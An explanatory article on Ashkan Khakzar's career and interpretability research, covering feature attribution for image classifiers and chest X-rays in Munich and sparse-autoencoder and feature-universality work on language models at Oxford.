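# Ashkan Khakzar: career and research, from explaining image classifiers in Munich to interpreting language models at Oxford

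## Career and collaborators, from 2018 to the present

Ashkan Khakzar is a machine-learning researcher who works on interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks reach their outputs. He earned his doctorate at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) under Nassir Navab, who heads a chair for computer-aided medicine. He then moved to the University of Oxford as a postdoctoral researcher with Philip Torr, a specialist in computer vision. In Munich he worked on networks that process images, mostly studying which parts of an image mattered to the network's answer. At Oxford, from 2024 on, he increasingly studied what networks represent internally and began to work on language models as well.

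Papers from the two periods use the word "feature" in different senses. An input feature is a part of the input, such as a pixel or a word. A feature of a model is an internal representation that becomes active for a particular concept.

### Explaining an output and interpreting a representation

Feature attribution methods score each number in a network's input by how much it mattered to the output. When the input is a photograph, the scores form a heat map, from which a viewer might conclude that the network relied on a dog's ears and ignored the sofa. These maps are easy to read but also easy to trust too much. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), which Khakzar co-wrote, points out that a map can look reasonable to a person even when the network relies on other input features, and that an odd-looking map can be correct. When two methods give different maps for the same picture,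 inspecting the maps therefore won't show which one is right.

Mechanistic interpretability studies what a trained network represents internally and what operations it performs on those representations. Khakzar and his fellow organisers of a 2025 workshop listed the field's questions in *The First Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision*, a proposal on the funding site Manifund: what the internal representations encode, what algorithm the network runs, and which interventions on its internals would change its outputs across inputs. Attribution scores leave these questions open because they relate the input to the output without describing what happens in between.

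If a bank clerk turns down a loan, someone can explain the output by identifying the two entries on the application form that tipped the decision, such as the salary and an old unpaid bill. Someone else might interpret a representation by discovering that the clerk privately sorts all applicants into "steady" and "drifting", types that the form doesn't mention, and uses the same types when deciding about overdrafts. The two entries account for only one refusal, while the discovery about the types, if it is right, also helps predict what the clerk will do with the next form.

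Such representations are hard to find by checking what activates each neuron, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, a property called polysemanticity. If a neuron in a language model becomes active for Korean text, legal disclaimers and recipes, a researcher who sees it active cannot tell which of these the model is processing, and switching the neuron off may disturb all of them. A common explanation is that a network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so each concept is spread over many neurons and the concepts overlap.

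A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for pulling the overlapping concepts apart. It is a small network trained to rebuild a model's internal activations from a few active features drawn from a large learned set. In a common form, the SAE takes a list of activations *x*, perhaps 2,000 numbers long, and computes a much longer list *f* = ReLU(*Wx* + *b*), perhaps 16,000 long, where *W* and *b* are learned and ReLU sets every negative number to zero. Each entry in *f* is one feature. The SAE then builds a copy *x̂* by adding up learned directions, one per feature, each in proportion to how active its feature is. Training minimises

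‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*f*‖₁

The first term penalises a poor copy, and the second penalises total feature activity, which pushes most entries of *f* to zero. λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. With only a few dozen features active at a time, each is more likely than a neuron to represent a single concept, though the formula doesn't guarantee this. The features also have no names, so a person or another model has to look at the inputs that activate a feature and work out what they share.

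### Munich, 2018 to 2023

Khakzar joined Navab's chair, Computer Aided Medical Procedures & Augmented Reality, as a doctoral candidate in November 2018. He listed his interests as interpreting neural networks, machine learning for medical imaging, and robotic medical imaging, though none of the papers his thesis later listed involved robotics. From summer 2019, he also helped run a practical course on machine learning for medical imaging and a seminar on deep learning for medical applications.

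Interpretability had a practical purpose in the medical work, since a network that reads a chest X-ray correctly for the wrong reason may fail on the next patient. Several of the Munich papers deal with chest images, including those of COVID-19 patients. Others, on which Khakzar was one of many authors, concern vertebral fractures or the brain lesions of multiple sclerosis. The papers on interpretability methods themselves appeared at general conferences, including CVPR, a leading one in computer vision, and NeurIPS, one of the largest in machine learning.

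The publication list in Khakzar's thesis, *Rethinking Feature Attribution for Neural Network Explanation* (2023), has twelve papers. Navab co-wrote all of them, Seong Tae Kim seven, and Yang Zhang, Yawei Li and Soroosh Baselizadeh three each. Khakzar is first or joint first author on eight. Zhang and Khakzar contributed equally to the 2021 NeurIPS paper, as did Khakzar, Pedram Khorsandi and Rozhin Nobahari to the 2022 CVPR paper.

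Khakzar submitted the thesis on 10 January 2023, and TUM accepted it on 13 July. The examiners were Navab, Bernt Schiele and Gustavo Carneiro, and Daniel Rückert was the chair. Khakzar graduated *summa cum laude*, according to the biography on Manifund. Five of the twelve papers make up the graded part of the thesis. They cover how to find trustworthy attributions, how to test them, and how to use them on medical images.

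The 2023 thesis also shows that Khakzar's later turn to studying models' internal representations began in Munich, although most of its methods are for feature attribution. Its opening chapter, "How Do Machines Think?", starts from Alan Turing's 1950 essay on whether machines can think. Khakzar wants to find out whether "meaningful representations of the world are forming" in trained models, and he borrows from cognitive psychology the idea that a mind forms an internal representation of its input, transforms it and then acts. Feature attribution does not test that idea. One of the medical chapters comes closer by looking instead for the concepts a network has learned, to see whether features related to disease arise without explicit cues.

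### Oxford, from 2023

Khakzar had moved to Oxford by 19 May 2023, two months before TUM accepted his thesis. That day he gave a talk at Wolfson College, Oxford, and OxTalks, the university's events listing, gives his affiliation as Oxford. He was still speaking about feature attribution. In the abstract he promised to cover the main approaches, the cases in which explanations "could lie", and several approaches beyond attribution.

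His new supervisor, Philip Torr, came from computer vision rather than medicine. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's profile *Philip Torr*, he earned a doctorate at Oxford, spent six years at Microsoft Research, and was elected to the Royal Society in 2021 for contributions to computer vision. Torr returned to Oxford in 2013 and founded the Torr Vision Group. By December 2026 the group had four senior researchers, nine research fellows and 21 graduate students, and interpretability was one of its many subjects. An earlier University of Oxford job description, *Postdoctoral Research Assistant in Machine Learning*, listed research topics under Torr ranging from continual learning (training a model on new tasks without losing its ability on old ones) to robustness against adversarial inputs and estimating a model's uncertainty. In July 2026 the university advertised a one-year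 post with the same title on the interpretability, safety and alignment of machine-learning systems.

Khakzar continued to work with his Munich collaborators after moving to Oxford. *AttributionLab*, from October 2023, lists Khakzar and Torr at Oxford, Yang Zhang at the National University of Singapore and Yawei Li at LMU Munich. Zhang and colleagues set a network's weights by hand so that they knew exactly which pixels it used, then checked whether attribution methods found those pixels.

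In 2024 Khakzar's work went in two directions, one of which was still about images. *Learning Visual Prompts for Guiding the Attention of Vision Transformers* (Rezaei, Jalili Sabet and colleagues, June 2024) concerns networks that divide an image into patches and compute how much weight each patch should give to the others. These weights are called attention. The researchers learned a small visual pattern that, when added to any image, drew a trained network's attention to the pattern's location. They needed no labelled images and did not retrain the network. Earlier visual prompts had relied on guesswork or on knowledge of the images in the training data. The method directs a network's attention to a chosen part of an image, whereas attribution methods identify which part the network used. Khakzar is the last author, listed after Torr. In this field the last author is often a supervisor,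 though the order alone does not prove that he was one. Rückert, who had chaired the thesis committee, is also a co-author.

The second image paper, *Latent Guard* (2024), appeared at the European computer-vision conference ECCV and describes a safety check on the text prompts that people give to image generators. The check looks for unsafe concepts rather than banned words, which a simple filter would look for. To train it, the researchers had a large language model write example prompts, then taught an added component to bring each prompt's representation close to those of the concepts it contains and push it away from others. Their test sets include prompts with synonyms and prompts deliberately altered to evade a filter, both of which can defeat a word list. Khakzar also announced a NeurIPS 2024 paper that evaluates how well vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and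 answer in text, recognise abstract shapes.

These papers all examine or steer foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data that people adapt to many tasks. On 24 April 2024, Khakzar gave a talk in London titled "Understanding Foundation Models through Interpretation and Evaluation", as one of five invited speakers at the British Machine Vision Association's meeting *Trustworthy Multimodal Learning with Foundation Models* (2024). That autumn he was the lead organiser of a workshop at ECCV on the visual abilities and limits of such models, and he held a second edition with Koepke and colleagues at CVPR in June 2025.

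Khakzar's other line of research led to language models. In August 2024, Khakzar announced an essay on a "cognitive revolution" in interpreting neural networks. On 12 September, Khakzar reported a grant from Google's Gemma 2 Academic Program for interpretability research on Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs trained on the Gemma 2 language models. A study of feature universality, the hypothesis that different models come to represent similar concepts in similar ways, followed that autumn.

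Khakzar also continued to work on images. With Rott Shaham, Gandelsman, Torr and others, he organised a workshop on mechanistic interpretability at CVPR 2025. In their Manifund proposal, the organisers argue that interpretability research is shifting towards language models and leaving a gap in the understanding of vision models. They knew of no earlier mechanistic interpretability workshop at a computer-vision conference.

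### The later collaborators and the last known post

Khakzar worked with new co-authors on the new subject. Fazl Barez, who worked on the feature-universality study, is a former postdoctoral researcher in Torr's group. The Foresight Institute's profile *Fazl Barez* (2026) lists him as a principal investigator at Oxford who leads research on AI safety, interpretability and governance. Constantin Venhoff, also at Oxford, is the first author of the 2025 work on how language models handle images. Sonia Joseph, of McGill University and Meta, and Neel Nanda are co-authors from outside Oxford. Nanda gave his affiliation as Google DeepMind in September 2025 as a co-author of Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues' *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025).

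All of them except Barez co-wrote *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff et al., December 2025) with Torr and Khakzar. The paper examines why many VLMs recall facts less well from a picture than from a name. Khakzar and Venhoff each list two affiliations, Oxford and MATS (ML Alignment and Theory Scholars), a programme that pairs researchers with experienced mentors in AI safety. The byline doesn't give Khakzar's role in the programme.

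That byline is the last dated evidence of a post at Oxford. By July 2026 the Torr Vision Group had moved Khakzar to its list of former members. The entry was still there on 2 December, with no leaving date or new employer.

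## Munich papers on which parts of an input matter

The technical argument of Khakzar's thesis starts from the disagreement between attribution methods. Other researchers still used the methods' maps to support claims about their models, and Khakzar doubted those claims. The danger was greatest in medicine, where a map that covers the lungs may reassure a clinician. The method may highlight prominent shapes in any X-ray, regardless of what the network relied on.

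### Why the methods disagree

The methods measure different things. These recur in the Munich papers:

- The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when a pixel changes slightly. It measures sensitivity close to the given image.
- Guided Backpropagation is a variant that passes only positive gradients back through the network. Its maps are crisp, but Weili Nie and colleagues showed in 2018 that it reconstructs parts of the image and does not explain the answer.
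- GradCAM combines the activations of a late layer, weighted by their effect on the output, and enlarges the result to the size of the image. This makes its maps blurry.
- Extremal Perturbations searches for the smallest region that is enough, on its own, to keep the network's answer.
- Integrated gradients adds up the gradients while the image fades in from a blank baseline. The scores sum to the difference between the outputs for the image and the baseline.

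Many methods judge a feature's importance by whether removing it changes the output, which can miss features the network uses. Khakzar's example is a picture of a Persian cat that a network can recognise from either the ears or the whiskers. Covering only the ears or only the whiskers doesn't change the output, so both get a score of zero even though the network must be using at least one of them.

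The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, avoids this by averaging the effect of adding a feature to every combination of the others. Suppose the network's score is 1 when the ears or whiskers are visible and 0 otherwise. Adding the ears to an empty picture raises the score by 1, but adding them to a picture with whiskers doesn't change it. The ears therefore get ½, as do the whiskers. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies a particular set of axioms, or required properties. One of these, the null-feature axiom, requires that a feature score zero if adding it to any combination never changes the output.

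Sundararajan, Taly and Yan had also reasoned from axioms in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). They required that a feature which changes the output get some credit, and that features get the same scores in two networks that compute the same function. They designed integrated gradients to meet these requirements because most known methods did not.

Khakzar did not think that axioms had settled which features matter. An exact Shapley value for *N* features takes 2^*N* runs of the network, and the approximations can break the axioms. "Removing" a pixel means replacing it with another value, and black is a poor choice if the object is black. The value of a group of pixels also differs from the sum of its pixels' values, so the result depends on whether one scores pixels or patches.

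### Following a path of neurons

The first of the three main papers began with Khakzar's curiosity about what happens inside a network when someone alters an image slightly to fool it. In VGG-16, a widely used image classifier, only about 60% of the neurons are active for a given picture. The rest output zero, and researchers call them dead for that picture. In 2018 Yulong Wang and colleagues found that they could switch off about 87% of the network and still get the same prediction for a picture. They treated the remaining neurons as the critical path for that picture.

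Their method was a form of pruning, which solves

min over *m* of *L*(Φ(*x*), Φ(*x*; *m* ⊙ *a*)), with at most κ ones in *m*

Here *a* lists the neurons' activations for the picture *x*, and *m* holds a 1 for each neuron to keep and a 0 for each to switch off. *L* measures how far the pruned network's output is from the original output, Φ(*x*).

*Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, 2021) showed, however, that the same output can come from a different route. Suppose a neuron receives +2 from one neighbour and −3 from another. The total is negative, so the neuron is inactive. If the second neighbour is switched off, the neuron has an activation of 2. It can then help to restore the original output, although it had no part in producing that output before.

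To show how badly this could go, the researchers wrote a pruning procedure that always removed the least important neuron that was still active. When they ran it on 1,000 pictures and kept 10% of the neurons, about 69% of those kept had been dead in the original network. With Wang and colleagues' method, the figure was about 8% when the search started with every neuron fully on, as in the original work, and higher when it started from random values. The objection therefore holds in principle, but its effect on the published results was limited.

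Khakzar and colleagues chose the path by contribution instead:

1. For each neuron, estimate how much the output would change if its activation *a* were zero. The quick estimate is |*a* · ∂Φ/∂*a*|. A slower one applies integrated gradients to the neuron. Both give a dead neuron exactly zero.
2. Rank all the neurons in the network and keep the top share, for example 10%.
3. Freeze every other neuron at its original activation, so that it no longer responds to changes in the image.
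4. Compute the gradient of the output with respect to the pixels through the path that remains. This "pathway gradient" is the attribution map.

An ordinary gradient can change sharply between nearly identical images because neurons switch on and off. Every neuron on the chosen path is above zero, so a small enough change to the image leaves them all on. The simplified network is then a linear function with a constant gradient. The researchers proved that each image has a neighbourhood where this holds, but they did not show that the neighbourhood is large.

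They checked the path by generating an image that maximised the network's output through that path alone. For a picture of figs, the image generated from a path with only 2% of the neurons also showed figs, while most of the pruned paths gave images that looked like noise.

They also tested the maps by deleting the pixels that each method ranked highest, retraining the network on the damaged images and measuring its accuracy. If the deleted pixels mattered, accuracy should fall, so a smaller area under the accuracy curve is better. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, that area was 0.574 for integrated gradients computed on neurons and 0.741 for the same calculation on pixels. The researchers suggested that neurons do better because each responds to pixels that belong together. GradCAM, an older and simpler method, scored about the same as the neuron version (0.584), but its maps were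 less sharp. Smoothing the neuron version's maps improved their score to 0.524, which suggests that the score depends partly on smoothness.

### An information bottleneck at the input

The second paper approaches importance through information. Karl Schulz and colleagues had introduced information bottleneck attribution (IBA) in 2020. It adds noise to a hidden layer of a trained network and finds out how much of the layer can be drowned out before the answer suffers. If *R* is the layer's activations and ε is noise, the bottleneck passes on

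*Z* = λ*R* + (1 − λ)ε

where λ holds a number between 0 and 1 for each activation. At 1 the activation passes untouched, and at 0 only noise gets through. The method chooses λ to maximise

*I*(*Y*, *Z*) − β*I*(*R*, *Z*)

The mutual information *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term rewards keeping information about the answer *Y*, the second penalises letting activations through, and β sets the balance between them. Activations that are still let through at the end carry information that the network needs.

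The result describes a hidden layer, but users want to know which pixels matter. Schulz and colleagues enlarged the layer's map to the size of the image, which blurs it and works only if the layer preserves the layout of the picture. Moving the bottleneck to an earlier, finer layer doesn't help, because the method approximates the distribution of *Z* with a bell curve. That approximation is reasonable deep in the network but overestimates the information near the input, so the optimisation removes too much. In one picture of a broom, the broom faded from the map as the bottleneck moved towards the image.

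In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), Zhang, Khakzar, Li and colleagues introduced InputIBA. Zhang and Khakzar were joint first authors. The method first solves the problem at a deep layer, where the approximation is sound. It then trains a generator to produce a noisy mask on the image that gives the same distribution of activations at that layer, against a second network trained to tell the two distributions apart. The mask gives a better estimate of what the bottleneck should pass at the input, and the method uses it to solve the original problem again, pixel by pixel. One map took 24 seconds on a high-end graphics card.

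On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, InputIBA did best when the researchers inserted or deleted pixels in order of importance and watched the output. In the retraining test on CIFAR-10, networks kept their accuracy until 70% of the pixels were gone when the researchers used integrated gradients or DeepSHAP, an approximation of the Shapley value, to choose which pixels to remove. Both methods have a strong mathematical basis, but they did not identify the pixels the networks needed.

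Zhang and colleagues also measured how tightly each map concentrated on the labelled object. InputIBA scored 0.476, the original IBA 0.356 and GradCAM 0.283. But Guided Backpropagation scored 0.421, despite evidence that it mostly redraws the image. A high score therefore shows that a map is sharp and well placed, but not whether it reflects what the network relies on, and the researchers used the measure only to assess sharpness.

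Khakzar's early work also covered text. For this paper, the team trained a four-layer LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text word by word, to label film reviews as positive or negative. The original IBA highlighted almost every word in a sample review, because an activation in an LSTM does not correspond to one word the way an activation in an image network corresponds to one region. InputIBA picked out relevant words and did well in the deletion tests. LIME, a method that fits a simple model to altered copies of the input, also found important words.

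### Testing explanations on images that the network generated

Tests on ordinary photographs are limited because nobody knows which parts of the image the network used. Boxes drawn around objects show what people look at. Deleting pixels creates images unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change because the image is strange. Retraining removes that problem but produces a different network from the one under study.

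In *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022), Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues used the network to generate their own test images. They started from random noise and adjusted the pixels of a small patch, keeping the network's weights fixed, until the patch had the effect they wanted. They moved the patch around as they adjusted it so that the result would not depend on its position.

To test the null-feature axiom, they needed a patch that means something to the network but is irrelevant to the answer under study. Take a goldfinch patch, which raises the network's goldfinch score *G*, and a teapot patch that should leave *G* alone. The optimisation adjusts the teapot patch to minimise

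*L*(teapot) + (*G*(both patches) − *G*(goldfinch patch))² + (*G*(teapot patch) − *G*(noise))²

The first term makes the network detect a teapot in the patch. The other terms penalise any effect the patch has on *G*, whether or not the goldfinch patch is present. Suppose *G* is 1 for noise alone, 9 with the goldfinch patch, 1 with the teapot patch and 9 with both. An attribution map for "goldfinch" should then assign no credit to the teapot patch. A map that assigns 6 points to the goldfinch patch and 2 to the teapot patch misplaces a quarter of the credit.

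Two further tests check whether the map changes with the class being explained. In the first, the image contains a patch for each of two classes, and the map should highlight the other patch when the user asks about the other class. In the second, the image contains only one patch, and a map for the class that the patch does not affect should not highlight it. The last test covers cases like the cat's ears and whiskers, where each of two patches produces the full score alone, and the map should highlight both.

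| Method | Credit to the irrelevant patch (lower is better) | Overlap of maps for two classes (lower is better) | Similarity of maps with one patch (lower is better) | Sharing between two sufficient patches (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 0.135 | 0.176 | 0.050 | 0.243 |
| IBA | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.295 | −0.223 |
| Extremal Perturbations | 0.047 | 0.039 | 0.759 | −0.680 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.534 | 0.344 | 0.759 | 0.212 |
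| Gradient | 0.835 | 0.469 | 0.684 | 0.310 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.704 | 0.555 | 0.979 | 0.703 |
| DeepSHAP | 1.03 | 0.507 | 0.934 | 0.221 |

GradCAM came closest to passing all the tests. Extremal Perturbations did best with two patches but highlighted the wrong patch when no other was available. It also tended to highlight only one of two sufficient patches, because it is designed to find the smallest region that is enough. Guided Backpropagation has the best score in the last column because it highlights every patch, relevant or not, so Khakzar and colleagues warned against reading that column on its own.

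They also found that applying IBA to earlier layers, which gives sharper maps, increased the credit given to the irrelevant patch from 0.211 to 0.315. The main comparison of nine methods did not include InputIBA or the pathway gradient, so these results do not show whether the group's own sharper maps would have passed.

The poor result for integrated gradients does not refute the mathematics behind it. The optimisation checked combinations in which each patch was either fully present or absent, and the teapot patch is irrelevant in those. Integrated gradients also passes through half-faded versions of the patch, which may well affect the goldfinch score. A patch with no overall effect can contain pixels whose effects cancel out. The researchers also had trouble balancing the terms of the optimisation, and this becomes harder with more patches.

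GradCAM's success calls for similar caution. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022), another controlled study, points out that some methods explain the whole network while others explain only its last stages, which is much easier. GradCAM normally starts from a late layer. The study's own test separates the parts of an input that could have influenced an output from those that could not. In *AttributionLab* (2023), Khakzar, Zhang and Li gained more control by setting a network's weights by hand, but this meant testing on networks that nobody would use in practice.

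### Chest X-rays

The medical papers examine whether a network that diagnoses accurately relies on the diseased part of the image. *Learning Interpretable Features via Adversarially Robust Optimization* (Khakzar, Albarqouni and Navab, 2019) used a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. Of the classifiers compared, CheXNet had the best diagnostic accuracy but the worst agreement with the boxes that mark disease.

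Their remedy was to train a network on images altered to mislead it:

min over θ of max over δ of *L*(*f*_θ(*x* + δ), *y*)

For each X-ray *x* with diagnosis *y*, the inner step looks for a tiny change δ that increases the network's error *L*. The outer step adjusts the weights θ to reduce the error on the altered image. This training was meant to make the network rely on more robust signs of disease. Its maps matched the boxes better for an enlarged heart, pneumonia and infiltration, but worse for nodules, which are small.

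The gradient maps also looked much cleaner. In the thesis, though, Khakzar cited this paper as a case in which the gradient disagreed with class activation maps, the method that GradCAM extends, and warned that a pleasing gradient map could mislead a clinician. Yang, Bennett and Duncan later reported supporting evidence in *Robust and Interpretable COVID-19 Diagnosis on Chest X-ray Images using Adversarial Training* (2023), where GradCAM maps agreed considerably more with radiologists' findings after adversarial training.

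During the pandemic, the Munich group adapted information bottleneck attribution (IBA) to X-rays. IBA stops once it has found enough evidence for the network's answer, but a doctor wants to see all of the evidence. *Explaining COVID-19 and Thoracic Pathology Model Predictions by Identifying Informative Input Features* (Khakzar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced Inverse IBA, which looks for the smallest part of the image whose removal leaves no evidence for the answer. In one COVID-19 X-ray, IBA marked two of the severely affected lung regions, while Inverse IBA marked all of them and one mildly affected region.

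Khakzar and colleagues also studied a network trained only on each patient's total severity score, from 0 to 18. Its maps correlated with the severity of the separate lung regions (0.44 to 0.48, against almost zero for random maps). In another experiment, they trained a disease classifier so that rare diagnoses counted for more. Its accuracy hardly changed (0.788 against 0.790 on a common measure), but the average overlap between its maps and the experts' boxes rose from 0.024 to 0.065, where 1 is a perfect match. Two networks with nearly the same accuracy can therefore rely on different evidence, although the overlap was low for both.

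Boxes help only when someone already knows where the disease is. Khakzar also hoped that explanations would expose networks that rely on spurious signals, such as patterns left by a particular scanner. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models to depend on signals they had planted in the data, then tested whether explanations would reveal those signals to a user who didn't know what to look for. They doubted that feature attribution or the two other kinds of explanation they examined would do so.

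In the other X-ray paper from 2021, *Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models*, Khakzar, Musatian and colleagues studied concepts inside the network instead of regions of the image. They objected that a heat map shows where the evidence lies but not what it means to the model. They used Network Dissection, an existing method that compares the places where an internal unit is most active with regions that experts have labelled. They counted a unit as a detector for a concept if the overlap reached 0.04. Because that threshold is lenient, the comparisons between networks matter more than the total number of detectors in each.

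A classifier trained with extra weight on rare diagnoses had 100 such detectors, compared with 65 without the extra weight, and again its accuracy did not improve. Detectors for particular diseases also appeared in networks trained only to tell healthy X-rays from unhealthy ones. Khakzar and colleagues applied integrated gradients to the internal units to find out whether a detector affected the answer. In the severe COVID-19 cases they presented, the unit that contributed most to the severity score was a detector for consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills the air spaces of the lung.

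## What language models represent: the 2024 essay and the study of shared features

In Munich, Khakzar only occasionally looked for concepts inside a network, as in the search for disease detectors. By August 2024 he thought interpretability research as a whole was turning to such work. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) compares this turn with one that psychology took in the 1960s. Adam Davies, the first author, worked at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. The essay reports no experiments. It classifies existing methods by what they try to explain and describes the weaknesses of each, which makes it the fullest statement of Khakzar's views on the field.

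### From behaviour to representations

Behaviourists dominated academic psychology in the 1950s. They held that psychologists could explain what people do through links between stimulus and response, without studying mental states. This left them with poor accounts of how people learn language, solve problems and hold information in working memory. Cognitive scientists then began to explain behaviour by how the mind represents and processes information.

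Davies and Khakzar see most deep-learning research as behaviourist because it judges models only by what they do. They also consider feature attribution behaviourist, since it only explains outputs, and say the same of counterfactual explanations, which describe how an input would have to change to produce a different output. These methods suited classifiers, because people mostly wanted to know why a classifier gave a particular answer. A language model learns from huge amounts of text before anyone gives it a specific task, which raises the broader question of what it has learned.

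They divided that question using David Marr's three levels of analysis for information-processing systems. The top level is the system's goal, the middle level is its representations and algorithms, and the bottom level is its physical or software implementation. In a pocket calculator, for example, the goal might be addition, the middle level would be binary numbers and the method of adding them digit by digit with carrying, and the implementation would be transistors.

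Davies and Khakzar split Marr's middle level in two. Semantic interpretation is the study of what properties a network represents and how they contribute to its behaviour, and algorithmic interpretation is the study of what operations the network performs on those representations. If a language model correctly continues "the keys to the cabinet" with "are", a semantic study might find that the model represents the subject as plural, while an algorithmic study would trace how that information reaches the verb. Without such work, describing a trained network at Marr's middle level explains little, because the representations are just lists of numbers and the algorithm is all the arithmetic between input and output.

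The comparison with behaviourism fits the question behind feature attribution better than it fits the methods. LIME treats a network as a behaviourist would, since it only needs to run the network on altered inputs. But class activation maps combine the activations of internal neurons, and Khakzar's critical-pathways method selects neurons before it scores pixels. Davies and Khakzar mention both as examples of using a network's internals to explain its outputs.

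According to the 2024 essay, researchers began to study saliency maps and internal neurons at about the same time, and attribution then attracted more attention. The essay describes the two approaches as complementary, because a hospital still needs to know why a network gave a certain diagnosis. The change it describes is mostly in the questions that researchers chose to work on, so "revolution" is a strong word for it.

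### Objections to the newer methods

The essay is just as critical of methods for studying a model's internals. One of the oldest is probing. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property such as a word's part of speech from a model's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the property, but the model may never use that information. A flexible probe may also learn the task by itself. Davies and Khakzar give the extreme case of a language model that learns to write captions from the output of a fixed image encoder. One could call the language model a probe, but its success would not show that the encoder can write captions.

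Researchers can test whether a model uses a property by erasing it from the activations and checking whether the output changes. However, Yanai Elazar and colleagues found that a property erased in an early layer can often be recovered from a later one, while a more thorough erasure may damage unrelated information. And if erasing either of two properties has the same effect, researchers cannot tell from the experiment which one explains the behaviour. Khakzar had met a related difficulty in attribution, where a network could recognise a cat by its ears or its whiskers.

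Algorithmic interpretation mostly consists of looking for circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular operation. For example, when a model is given "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", an induction circuit completes the name by copying "ley" from earlier in the text. Researchers can test the circuit with activation patching, in this case by copying its activations into a run on another sentence. If the model then continues "the argument must be val" with "ley" instead of "id", the circuit has had the expected effect.

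Davies and Khakzar object that researchers had found circuits in real-world language models only after specifying the full algorithm, so they could easily miss one that nobody had thought of. Studies that consider only attention heads, the units that move information between words, also miss whatever the other layers do. In some cases, switching off a random circuit had an effect similar to switching off the proposed one. Another study suggested that a single model could run two algorithms for the same task at once.

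With SAEs, researchers do not have to choose properties in advance, but the features still need labels. In the largest study at the time, SAEs learned up to 34 million features from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in pictures and in text in several languages. Davies and Khakzar ask how many of the other features are as clear. People cannot label millions of features by hand, so language models do it, and other models may check the labels, which allows errors to build up. Strengthening the bridge feature made Claude mention the bridge in unrelated answers. This supports the label but does not rule out that other features contribute just as much.

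Researchers also have to label the features of each new SAE, whereas they can use one set of labelled sentences to probe any model. Davies and Khakzar complain that this adds work and prevents direct comparisons between models or layers. Labelling features has since become easier to automate, but researchers still have to repeat it for each SAE. In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) had GPT-5 mini write a description of each of the 36,864 features from one layer of SmolLM2. After the 2024 essay, Khakzar worked on MoE-X, a language model meant to be interpretable without an SAE.

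### Pairing features from two models

If features in different models matched, a label for one could also serve for the other. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) tested the weaker hypothesis that the exact features differ between models but the relations among them are similar. They posted the study as a preprint in October 2024 and, by the fourth version in May 2025, had changed the title to the more cautious *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. The record lists no journal or conference.

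Michael Lan conceived the study during an internship hosted by Torr's group and ran the experiments with help from Austin Meek. Barez helped with the design and the writing. Khakzar, Torr and David Krueger are listed as having advised throughout the project.

The comparison has five steps:

1. Run the same text through both models and record how active each SAE feature is at each token, the word or piece of a word that a model processes as a unit. The main comparisons used 22,500 or 30,000 tokens.
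2. Pair each feature in one model with the feature in the other whose activity correlates with it most strongly.
3. Discard pairs that respond strongly to punctuation, spaces or padding, and pairs with no word in common among the five tokens that activate each feature most. Also discard cases where several features share one partner.
4. Take the direction that each remaining feature has in its SAE's decoder, the part that rebuilds the activations, and compare the two sets of directions.
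5. Repeat the comparison with random pairings to see what score chance would produce.

The fourth step has to allow for two models arranging the same concepts in the same way but along different axes. For example, a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 4) has sides 3, 4 and 5 long. Turning it by 90 degrees moves the corners to (0, 0), (0, 3) and (−4, 0), which changes most of the coordinates but none of the side lengths.

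Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares such distances. If *x*ᵢ and *y*ᵢ are the directions of the *i*-th pair of features, it computes

*D*ᵢⱼ = ‖*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ‖ and *E*ᵢⱼ = ‖*y*ᵢ − *y*ⱼ‖

for every two pairs, and then the rank correlation between *D* and *E*. The score is high if features that are relatively close in one model, such as "king" and "queen", are also relatively close in the other. The two triangles score 1. If someone pairs the first corner of one with the second corner of the other, and the second with the first, the score falls to 0.5. This is why the features need partners before the comparison starts.

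Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) compares directions instead of distances. It puts the *x*ᵢ and *y*ᵢ into two tables and reduces each to its main directions of variation, which gives *X′* and *Y′*. It then finds the weights *a* and *b* that maximise

corr(*X′a*, *Y′b*)

It looks for a direction in each model such that the positions of paired features along the two directions correlate. It then repeats the search for further directions, each uncorrelated with those already found, and averages the correlations.

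SVCCA ignores some differences that lower the RSA score. If the side of length 3 grows to 6, the order of the side lengths changes and RSA gives 0.5, while SVCCA still gives 1 because a stretched shape can line up perfectly with the original. But with only three points, SVCCA would give 1 for any two triangles, so it needs many features to be informative.

### Scores for the pairs that remained

When Lan and colleagues compared layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B with layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA gave 0.70, against 0.009 for random pairings. RSA gave only 0.195, although random pairings scored almost zero. The main directions therefore matched fairly well, but the distances between features in one model did not closely predict those in the other. Middle layers generally matched best. The first layer of each model never matched significantly, perhaps because it has few recognisable concepts.

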